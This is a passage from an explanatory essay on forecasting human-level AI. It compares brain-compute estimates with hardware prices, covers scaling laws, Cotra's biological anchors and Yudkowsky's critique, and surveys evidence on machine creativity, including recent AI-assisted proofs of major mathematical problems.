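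Moravec's forecast was more accurate, because his estimate of 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second is within reach of $1,000 of hardware at 16-bit precision and below what the same money buys at 8-bit. Grace (2015) converted his figure from MIPS to about 3 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s, which the 2022 gaming card had already passed. His original date was also more accurate than his revised one. Muehlhauser notes that in 2009 Moravec expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain in 20 to 30 years. However, Moravec was thinking of general-purpose computers, and a graphics chip reaches its peak speed only on problems that it can split into thousands of parts and process at the same time.

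The table applies the formula to several estimates, starting from Epoch's average of 9 × 10<sup>13</sup> at the end of 2025. Epoch finds that price-performance doubles every 1.7 years. The 90% interval for that figure, 1.4 to 2.3 years, gives the range in the last column.

| Estimate of the brain | Operations per second | Compared with $1,000 of chips | Date of match | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
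| Carlsmith, low end | 10<sup>13</sup> | One-ninth | Passed | Passed |
| Moravec | 10<sup>14</sup> | 1.1 times | 2026 | 2026 |
| Carlsmith, probably enough | 10<sup>15</sup> | 11 times | 2032 | 2031–2034 |
| Kurzweil | 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 230 times | 2039 | 2037–2044 |
| Carlsmith, high end; Bostrom, upper limit | 10<sup>17</sup> | 1,100 times | 2043 | 2040–2049 |
| Each neuron as a deep network | 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 23 million times | 2068 | 2060–2082 |

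These dates depend on the $1,000 threshold, which Grace thought much too strict. She calculated that a computer that lasts three years and does the work of someone paid $50 an hour should be worth about $1 million. That sum now buys about 9 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second, more than four times Kurzweil's estimate and close to Bostrom's upper limit.

Enough chips to match Kurzweil's estimate cost about $230,000, or $9 an hour if they run continuously for three years. On most of these estimates, then, the price of chips is no longer the obstacle for a company.

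### Why prices fall more slowly than Kurzweil expected

If price-performance doubled every year, as Kurzweil expected, it would grow about 34 million-fold in 25 years. It would grow about 27,000-fold with Epoch's doubling time of 1.7 years, and about 1,900-fold with the longest doubling time in Epoch's interval, 2.3 years.

Even Epoch's rate is an uncertain guide to the next 25 years, because it comes from only three years of sales. Much of the measured growth came from one change of product, the switch to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Price-performance grew by 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as companies made the switch.

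Kurzweil had explained the yearly doubling by pointing out that smaller transistors also switch faster. But clock speeds have risen little since the mid-2000s. Until then, a transistor's power use shrank along with its area, a pattern called Dennard scaling, so engineers could fit more transistors on a chip and run them faster without overheating it. When transistors became very small, they began to leak current, and their power use stopped falling in step with their size.

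Engineers found other ways to make chips faster. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, credits more transistors and designs specialised for AI, with extra gains from number formats that use fewer bits. The gains from shorter formats will run out soon. Going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings, and only two more are possible before the format reaches a single bit.

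Memory shortages could also slow the trend. AI chips need large amounts of very fast memory, and three companies make nearly all of it. In late 2025, demand from data centres exceeded the supply of memory chips, and prices rose sharply. Epoch's series would not show most of such a price rise because it ends in 2025 and uses one fixed price for nearly every chip.

Electricity limits the number of human-level machines more than it delays the first one. An H100 uses up to 700 watts, 35 times as much as a brain. If Carlsmith is right that 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second is enough, one H100 matches the brain's computing speed, and at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour it costs 7 cents an hour to power. But a million of them would need 700 megawatts, as much as a large power station produces, not counting cooling. Power stations and grid connections take years to build, so a shortage of electricity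 could keep human-level machines scarce after they first appear.

### What speed per dollar leaves out

Most price figures for computing power cover only the chip. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), a widely used series, leaves out electricity, cooling and buildings. It also uses each chip's theoretical peak speed, which real programs rarely reach.

The figures also leave out memory, which would be the bigger problem for anybody trying to copy a brain. If each of 100 trillion synapses takes one byte, the copy needs 100 terabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so storing the synapses would take 1,250 chips costing over $30 million, even if a single chip could do all the arithmetic. Carlsmith mentions that the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the connections in his brain simulation. He did not have that much memory,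 so his program recomputed them at every step. A machine that does not copy the brain may need much less memory and fewer operations.

Stored numbers also have to reach the circuits that use them. An H100 can fetch about 3 trillion bytes a second from its memory but perform 1,000 trillion operations, so it has to use each byte about 300 times to stay busy. AI companies manage this partly by answering many users at once and using each number they fetch for all of them. Running a single train of thought would leave most of the chip idle. The brain has less of this problem because it stores information where it uses it.

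AI Impacts measured communication for this reason. It estimated that matching the brain's TEPS would cost between $4,700 and $170,000 an hour, whereas Grace had put the cost of Moravec's 100 million MIPS at about $3 an hour in 2015.

A computer that is fast enough to run a human-level program may be far too slow to create one. Carlsmith gives the example of an image-recognition network that needs about 10<sup>10</sup> operations to classify a picture but took 10<sup>19</sup> to train, a billion times as many. People also take a long time to train. If the brain does 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, it has done about 10<sup>24</sup> by the age of 30, and $1,000 worth of today's chips would take about 360 years to do as many.

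## Whether ability follows computing power

Comparing a computer's speed with the brain's helps forecast machine intelligence only if AI improves as computing power grows. In 1998, Moravec supported that premise with the record of vision, speech and character-reading programs. Researchers have since tested it much more precisely on language models, which get smoothly better at predicting text as developers use more computing power to train them. This trend does not show when models will gain any particular ability.

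### Scaling laws

A language model's parameters are the adjustable numbers that set the strength of its connections. Tokens are the words or pieces of words that it learns to predict, and its loss measures how badly it predicts them. A loss of 2 means that the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 13.5% (*e*<sup>−2</sup>).

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. They found that if developers divide their training compute *C* well between a larger model and more text, the loss follows a power law:

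*L* ∝ *C*<sup>−0.05</sup>

Ten times as much compute lowers the loss by about 11%. Halving the loss would take about a million times as much (2<sup>20</sup>), if the trend held that far. The number of parameters mattered much more than their arrangement. Changing a network's width relative to its depth by a factor of 40 made only a slight difference. These results supported Moravec's side of the argument, because they suggested that developers could improve a model predictably without redesigning it.

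A simple formula gives the training compute of a model with *N* parameters that learns from *D* tokens:

*C* ≈ 6*ND*

For each token, the computer does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of six. OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations.

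Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most of any extra compute on larger models. With ten times as much compute, they advised making the model 5.5 times as large and using only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and concluded that model size and the amount of text should grow at the same rate, about 3.2 times each for the same increase in compute. They attributed the earlier mistake partly to the training schedule, which sets how strongly each new batch of text changes the parameters. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for every model and measured the loss partway through, which made short training runs look less effective than they were.

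Hoffmann and colleagues described the loss with this formula:

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*<sup>α</sup> + *B*/*D*<sup>β</sup>

*E* is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is from having too little text.

Their published constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a graph and found that the published formula did not fit them. Hoffmann's team had rounded the constants too much, and their fitting program had stopped too early. The corrected formula is

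*L* = 1.82 + 482/*N*<sup>0.348</sup> + 2,085/*D*<sup>0.366</sup>

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as an existing model, Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters and learned from more than four times as much text. The corrected formula gives these losses:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 2.00 |
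| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.97 |
| Ten times Chinchilla's compute | 220 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.92 |
| A hundred times Chinchilla's compute | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.89 |

Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide range of tasks. It scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, more than seven points above Gopher. By the corrected formula, a well-balanced model could have matched Gopher's loss with about half of Gopher's compute, so better planning would have helped about as much as doubling the compute.

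The last two rows of the table are rough. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that Hoffmann's formula becomes less accurate the further researchers extrapolate beyond the models they fitted it to. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats scaling laws as local fits to data, because different conditions can give different slopes. No theory guarantees that a curve measured on small models will hold for models a thousand times larger.

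### Why the loss does not predict abilities

The fall in loss from 2.00 to 1.97 looks tiny beside the seven-point rise on MMLU, and nobody could have worked out one from the other. Loss is an average over every token in a text, and predicting many of those tokens takes little more than knowledge of spelling, grammar or common phrases. Learning long multiplication would improve a model's predictions of very few tokens, so its average loss would hardly change.

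Success at a task can also appear suddenly even when the skill behind it improves steadily. Suppose a model has to write a 20-digit answer with every digit correct. If it gets each digit right 80% of the time, about 1% of its answers are correct. At 95% per digit the figure is 36%, and at 99% it is 82%. Someone who counts only fully correct answers will see almost no ability for a long time, then a rapid rise.

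People who follow the trends closely still misjudge when abilities will arrive. In August 2025 Benjamin Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) gives two reasons why his early forecasts were too slow. He did not know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and he did not appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%.

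The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022 cover only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now add a second stage, reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This can greatly improve a model's mathematics or programming without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

### Cotra's biological anchors

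The most detailed attempt to turn computing power into a date is a report that Ajeya Cotra wrote in 2020 for Open Philanthropy. She asked when a developer could afford to train a "transformative model", one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did if people ran many copies of it. Such a model need not match people at everything, so her forecast differs slightly from one of human-level intelligence. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* sets out her method:

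1. **Estimate the brain's computing power.** This says how much computing a comparable model would need to do the work of one second of human thought.
2. **Estimate the compute needed to train such a model with the methods of 2020.** The brain does not settle this, so Cotra used several comparisons with biology, which she called anchors, and gave each a weight.
3. **Estimate when someone could afford that much.** Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the requirement every two to three years and that the price of computing would halve every two and a half. After a rapid rise up to 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years, up to 1% of the largest country's GDP.

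| Anchor | Basis for the training requirement | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computing from birth to age 32 | 10<sup>28</sup> | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback within seconds or minutes | 10<sup>32</sup> | 15% |
| Genome | A model with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10<sup>33</sup> | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same network with feedback after minutes to days | 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> | 30% |
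| Neural network, long horizon | The same network with feedback after weeks to decades | 10<sup>37</sup> | 20% |
| Evolution | All the computing by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10<sup>41</sup> | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is far too low.

The "horizon" is roughly how much experience a model needs before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. A wrong word can be spotted at once, while a bad business plan may take a year to fail. If the horizon is a thousand times longer, training takes hundreds of times as much compute. Cotra considered the length of the horizon the largest source of uncertainty.

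The evolution anchor has an even weaker basis. Cotra assumed that about 10<sup>21</sup> animals were alive at any time and that the average one had the computing power of a nematode, a tiny worm. The anchor also treats evolution as a search for intelligence that engineers would have to repeat with the same amount of computation.

Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* combined computing requirements with assumptions about cost to estimate a 10% chance of a transformative model by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100. Cotra warned that many of the inputs "aren't pinned down well".

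### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, thought that better inputs would not rescue the method. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, argued through imagined conversations that the date depends on three things:

- how much computing power people have,
- how much they know about building minds, and
- how much computing power it takes to build one at a given level of knowledge.

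A forecaster can graph the first. The second is much harder to measure, and almost nothing is known about the third. Yudkowsky gives the example of Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*, which projected that supercomputers would reach 10<sup>13</sup> operations per second by about 2010 and that human-level AI would arrive with them. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008 without producing human-level AI.

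Yudkowsky also doubted that the brain's computing power was relevant to how much a machine would need. The brain uses 20 watts, but nobody would conclude from this that the first intelligent machine must use 20 watts too. He expected researchers to find a method that needs less computing than training enormous networks, because they look for such methods.

His sharpest criticism concerned the assumption that better algorithms halve the computing requirement every two to three years. If they do, the methods of 2006 should have been able to do anything AI could do in 2021, given about fifty times as much computing power. Yet in 2006 researchers were only beginning to find ways to train networks with several layers. A steady halving time describes discoveries that let an existing method run with less computing power, but not those that make a task possible for the first time.

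Cotra's defenders replied that she had allowed for cheaper routes. By the time developers can afford the brute-force route, they will have taken it or a cheaper one, so her calculation gives a rough latest date for a transformative model. This is a good answer to the complaint that researchers will find better methods, but it works only if the brute-force route leads to a transformative model at all. Yudkowsky thought it probably did not. He suspected that models built like GPT-3 would stop improving at a level not far above it.

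Yudkowsky's suspicion about GPT-3 now looks wrong about the broad approach, because language models built on the same foundations have improved far beyond GPT-3. But developers added reinforcement learning and long reasoning as well as using larger networks and more text, so the improvement does not show what size alone would have achieved. Yudkowsky's point about the unknown requirement does not depend on that suspicion.

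### How the forecast held up

In February 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander compared Cotra's inputs with what had happened, in the Astral Codex Ten post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* He found that she had predicted spending and hardware prices fairly well but missed the trend towards longer training runs. Her main error was to expect algorithms to become only about 30% more efficient each year, when Epoch AI estimates that they became three times as efficient each year.

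Cotra based her figure mainly on image recognition, where the compute needed to match AlexNet, a network from 2012, halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for a transformative model because researchers could not work on it directly. Even without that adjustment, the compute needed would fall by a factor of only 1.7 a year. Later research found that algorithmic progress can differ by a factor of ten between hard tasks and easy ones, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements.

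Alexander reports that Cotra and Tom Davidson, who extended her model in 2023, forecast that effective compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year. The figure based on Epoch's data was 10.7-fold, combining a 3.6-fold increase in computing with a 3.0-fold gain from better algorithms. Computing alone therefore grew as fast as they had expected from computing and algorithms together.

A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. It starts from GPT-3's 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations in 2020 and assumes that growth never slows:

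| Anchor | Date at 3.6 times a year | Date at 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2028 | 2024 |
| Short horizon | 2035 | 2028 |
| Genome | 2037 | 2029 |
| Medium horizon | 2040 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 2044 | 2033 |
| Evolution | 2051 | 2037 |

Cotra's own dates were later because she expected growth to slow. At the faster rate, computing power would meet the long-horizon requirement only about five years after the short-horizon one, even though the two differ by a factor of 100,000.

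Alexander concluded that correcting one or two inputs would have made the forecast very good. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that estimating the compute needed for AGI was the hard part, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. Neither verdict is certain yet, because nobody has trained a transformative model and learned how much compute it takes. The calculation counts against the lifetime anchor, since developers passed its median around 2024 without producing such a model. The long-horizon anchor also looks less plausible now. Models that learn mainly by predicting the next token, with further training on problems they can finish quickly, can complete some tasks that take people hours. They seem to need much less training on year-long tasks than that anchor assumed.

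Updated versions of Davidson's model predict full automation of the economy by about 2030, rather than his earlier date of about 2040. *Takeoff speeds update* assumes faster growth in compute and algorithms. It also lowers the estimate of the compute needed for AGI, because current systems could already automate a few per cent of AI research. The new date therefore rests partly on what AI systems can do, which could not have been known in advance from trends in computing power.

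### How fast effective compute is growing

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading models has grown about five times a year. Alexander's lower figure also reflects what companies plan to spend over the next few years.

A model trained with more compute is not always more capable. OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier, yet GPT-5 was more capable. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) judged that GPT-5 was probably not built on a much better pretrained model. This was some evidence that OpenAI expected more from extra reinforcement learning than from extra pretraining.

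The Epoch Capabilities Index estimates the difficulty of many tests and the ability of many models together, so it can compare models that took different tests. Its units are arbitrary, so a score of 150 does not mean 50% more ability than a score of 100. Epoch finds that the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, nearly twice as fast as before. Training compute did not start growing twice as fast in 2024, so the change fits the arrival of reasoning training much better. METR likewise found that compute growth did not cause the more recent acceleration at Anthropic.

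Estimates of how quickly algorithms improve range from about 3 to about 60 times a year. Because effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic gains, the fair way to divide the credit is to add logarithms. If training compute grows five times a year and algorithms improve by a factor of *g*, the share that comes from hardware is

ln 5 / (ln 5 + ln *g*)

For *g* = 3, this is 1.61 / (1.61 + 1.10), or 59%. The last column below shows how long effective compute would take to grow 10,000-fold. In a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson guessed that AI that could do all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI that could do 20% of them.

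| Algorithms' yearly gain | Effective compute's yearly growth | Hardware's share | Time to grow 10,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 15 times | 59% | 3.4 years |
| 6 times | 30 times | 47% | 2.7 years |
| 16 times | 80 times | 37% | 2.1 years |
| 60 times | 300 times | 28% | 1.6 years |

"Hardware" here includes larger budgets and longer training runs as well as better chips. The falling price of computing, on which Moravec and Kurzweil based their dates, contributes much less. If price-performance doubles every 1.7 years, it grows about 1.5-fold a year. This accounts for 15% of the total gain even if algorithms improve only threefold a year, and less if they improve faster.

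### Why nobody can separate hardware from algorithms

The percentages look more exact than they are, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments on hardware. Hoffmann and colleagues needed more than 400 training runs to discover how to balance model size and the amount of training text, yet their discovery counts as algorithmic progress.

When Cotra studied the recent acceleration, she assumed that discovery depends equally on labour and on compute for experiments. On that assumption, five times as much experimental compute would speed up discovery by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, with no extra researchers. In the table, all of those discoveries would count as algorithmic progress. If companies stopped buying chips, progress from both compute and algorithms would slow.

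Algorithmic gains are also hard to measure. Researchers measure them by how much less compute a new method needs to match an old result. That works if the old method could have reached the same result with more compute. If the old method could not do the task at any affordable size, the gain has no clear numerical value. Part of the spread from 3 to 60 comes from researchers choosing different tasks and starting points.

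Training compute is also an incomplete measure of what a company spends, and companies that use the same amount can have quite different aims. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that Hoffmann's balance, about 20 tokens per parameter, is best only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. Developers often train a small model on far more text than that, because it is cheaper to run for millions of users. Others let the model reason for longer when people use it, which takes more compute.

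### What survives of Moravec's premise

Progress in AI has required computing power. Several of the ideas behind modern AI are decades old but did not work well until researchers had enough hardware. The scaling laws partly explain this, because a small network trained on little text has a high loss however carefully someone builds it.

To predict from computing power when machines would match humans, Moravec also had to know how much would be enough, and forecasters still don't know. The AI Futures Project no longer bases its estimate on the brain. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimates the requirement by extrapolating from what models can already do, how much they speed up programmers and how much revenue they earn. The target is an AI so good at programming that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than lose AI help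 with coding. Although both used the same model of effective compute, in August 2026 Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance of reaching this target by April 2030, while Lifland gave the same chance by October 2070.

The current rate of growth also cannot last for a quarter of a century. If training compute grows fivefold a year while chips improve 1.5-fold, companies have to make up the remaining factor of 3.3, mostly by spending more. At that rate, the cost of a training run would rise from $100 million today to about the world's annual economic output in less than twelve years. Redwood Research expected growth in compute to start slowing around 2029. Researchers could then test a smaller share of their promising ideas, so algorithms would probably improve more slowly too, unless AI had taken over enough of the research to compensate. Forecasts of human-level machines in the 2040s therefore have to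 estimate progress under conditions that differ from those of the past decade.

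## Whether machines now think creatively and work independently

The quarter-century forecast is about whether models will produce valuable new ideas and do work that no person has to correct at each stage, not about how much computing power goes into them. The best-known argument that machines cannot originate anything predates the electronic computer by about a century.

In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do.

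Alan Turing, who had worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer, replied in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He argued that if originating something means owing nothing to earlier instruction, people may not do it either, since nobody can be sure that their ideas did not grow from what they were taught. If it means surprising people, machines often did surprise him. Turing rejected the objection that he was surprised only because he had not worked out the consequences of his instructions. He thought it wrongly assumed that anyone who knows a set of facts also knows everything that follows from them.

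Turing also proposed building a machine that would learn as a child does, and he expected its teacher to know little about what happened inside it. Developers of language models are in that position. They choose the training method and data, but nobody orders the model to take a particular step in a proof. Lovelace described Babbage's engine accurately, but her description doesn't fit these systems. Whether they produce ideas that are both new and valuable is a separate question that people can test.

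### Three kinds of creativity

In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished three ways of having a creative idea:

- A person can combine familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as physicists did when they compared the atom to a solar system.
- A person can explore a style or a set of rules. Bach wrote preludes and fugues in every major and minor key and found out how much the existing system of keys allowed.
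- A person can change the rules, so that ideas become possible that the old rules excluded. Nineteenth-century mathematicians dropped Euclid's assumption about parallel lines and obtained new geometries.

The most famous creative act by a machine before language models was exploration within the existing rules of Go. In 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol, and commentators at first took its move 37 in the second game for a mistake. The move helped AlphaGo win the game, and the program estimated that a human player would have chosen it about once in ten thousand times.

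Boden thought combining ideas would be hard for computers because people draw on an enormous store of associations to do it. Language models have now acquired such a store by learning to predict text, so they should be good at combining ideas.

### Experiments with ideas and stories

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford University compared a language model's research ideas with those of 49 specialists in language processing. Each specialist wrote up one idea, and the model produced ideas on the same seven topics. The team put all the ideas into one format and style, and 79 specialists then scored them without knowing where they came from. The model's ideas averaged about 5.6 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas about 4.8. Reviewers rated the model's ideas slightly less feasible, but the difference was small enough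 to be due to chance.

For *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), the same team randomly assigned each of 43 researchers one of the ideas to carry out. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours on the work and wrote a short paper, which other specialists reviewed blind. After this test, scores for novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality fell much further for the model's ideas than for the human ideas, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

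Someone who reads a proposal has to imagine the results, so an idea can score well by sounding original. Carrying out the idea shows whether it has any value, so the later study is the better test of creativity. But that study covered only 43 projects in one field, and the ideas came from a 2024 model far weaker than today's.

Psychologists have simpler tests that many more people can take. In the Divergent Association Task, a person names ten nouns as different from one another as possible, and a computer scores how far apart their meanings are. *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (2026), by Antoine Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues, compared several models with 100,000 people. GPT-4 beat the human average, but the higher-scoring half of the people averaged higher than every model, and the top tenth were further ahead. The test measures only how much the words differ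 in meaning, so a high score is weak evidence that a person or model can come up with useful ideas.

Models do worse when researchers compare their answers with each other. When Si's team had the model generate 4,000 ideas on a topic, only about 200 were distinct. Liwei Jiang and colleagues found the same repetition in models from different companies in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025). They asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and most answers were versions of two ideas, that time is a river and that time is a weaver. The models learn from much the same text, and later training pushes them towards answers that most people like.

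This sameness carries over to people who use the models. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) asked about 300 people to write very short stories and let some of them use ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories written with up to five AI ideas about 8% more novel and 9% more useful than those written without AI, where usefulness included whether a publisher could develop the story. But the AI-assisted stories were about a tenth more similar to one another.

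Variety matters a great deal in fiction but less in mathematics, because a mathematician needs only one proof that works and can throw away thousands of similar failures.

### Mathematics with known answers

Mathematics gives the strongest evidence of machine creativity, partly because a proof's correctness doesn't depend on who finds it. For several years the hardest standard test was FrontierMath, a set of mostly unpublished problems that mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI. Its top level, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems, and the best system solved about 5% of them in July 2025. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on Tier 4, and that Epoch had declared the tier saturated because AI had solved every problem in it at least once. The later score comes from a corrected set of 43 problems, because Epoch had found errors in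 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

The people who wrote these problems already knew the answers. A solution can be new to the model, but it cannot show that a machine has discovered anything. To show that, a machine has to solve a problem that nobody has solved before, and someone has to check that no earlier solution exists.

In October 2025, OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. They had not checked whether the problems had already been solved. The website they relied on listed a problem as open if its owner, Thomas Bloom, did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed, which was useful but not creative.

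Real solutions followed within months. GPT-5.4 settled a question about hypergraphs, which are networks whose links can join more than two points. Epoch, which rates a collection of unsolved problems by how interesting they are, rated this one "moderately interesting". In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had resolved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* calls this the first time a language model had resolved a somewhat famous problem.

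### Open problems, by the hundred

In August OpenAI published solutions to ten problems and said that nobody had made progress on the main result of any of them for at least a decade. Willison (2026) noted in *1st August 2026* that the company put the cost of each solution at under $2,000 but did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

A month later OpenAI claimed to have solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had wanted to know for about ninety years whether a smooth flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can. In the proof, a smooth outside force drives a fluid that starts at rest. A vortex then spirals inwards and spins faster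 as its core shrinks, until the equations stop giving a finite answer.

The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI started with about 100 AI agents and ended with as many as 10,000. The agents worked for 88 hours and sent each other 2.7 million messages. Translating the proof into a form that a computer could check took another 17 hours. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) puts the computing cost at $6–10 million, or $15–20 million including the attempts on other problems.

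On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company had posed about 4,000 problems to a model and used one fixed procedure for most of them. The average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. If each group answers one problem, the model produced something worth publishing for roughly one problem in eleven. The true success rate could be higher, because OpenAI left out results it considered minor, or lower, because some manuscripts may be wrong.

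According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI withdrew three of the papers within a day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Some of the rest are almost unreadable. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and said he would have binned it as a journal editor.

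On 26 October OpenAI claimed to have solved part of another Millennium problem by proving that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe subatomic forces, is mathematically sound. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the proof builds on techniques Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The proof does not address the other part, the "mass gap", which requires showing that the theory predicts no massless particles.

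### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It implies that the number of primes up to any point differs as little as possible from the estimate given by a known formula.

Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for mathematical arguments. A small program called the kernel checks every step against the basic rules of logic and rejects any that does not follow. According to the Hindustan Times article *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others. Lean also works very differently from a language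 model, so it rejects a model's false argument even when the argument is fluent.

A proof can pass these checks and still prove the wrong thing if someone stated the problem incorrectly. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers ruled this out in a day. They isolated a statement of the hypothesis that specialists had already vetted, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several proof checkers accepted it, including two that have been formally proved never to accept a false argument. The volunteers declared "full confidence" in the result. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) adds that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found no hidden assumptions in any of the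 175,187 modules.

The same day, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University published a stronger Navier–Stokes result, in which the fluid breaks down with no outside force. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* describes both announcements. The table shows how far people had checked each major claim by early December 2026.

| Result | Checks so far | Still missing | Source |
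|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force | The Lean code compiles, and mathematicians generally think it correct | A readable explanation | NPR |
| 722 manuscripts | Lean accepts many of the proofs | Full verification of about half the results | Fakti.bg |
| Soundness of Yang–Mills theory | Five physicists confirmed that the Lean code addresses the right problem | Publication of the 1,147-page written proof | Mint |
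| Riemann hypothesis | Volunteers certified the statement and the proof | A full account that people can read | Lean and Mathlib communities |
| Navier–Stokes without an outside force | None from outside the team by late November | A numerical certificate on which the proof depends | Hindustan Times |

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his team compared the Lean code for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof with the 166-page paper and found that they do not match. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

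The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to give Alpöge its prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, says in IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the prize's rules date from "a pre-AI era".

### Which kind of creativity the results show

Most of these results look like exploration. Mathematicians were already close to an answer on Navier–Stokes, and Martin Hairer, a mathematician in Lausanne, told NPR that everyone expected it to be the next Millennium problem solved. For Yang–Mills, the physicist Edward Witten saw great complexity but no obvious obstacle in Balaban's programme, and thought that ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. The model took a known method further than people had found the time or patience to take it.

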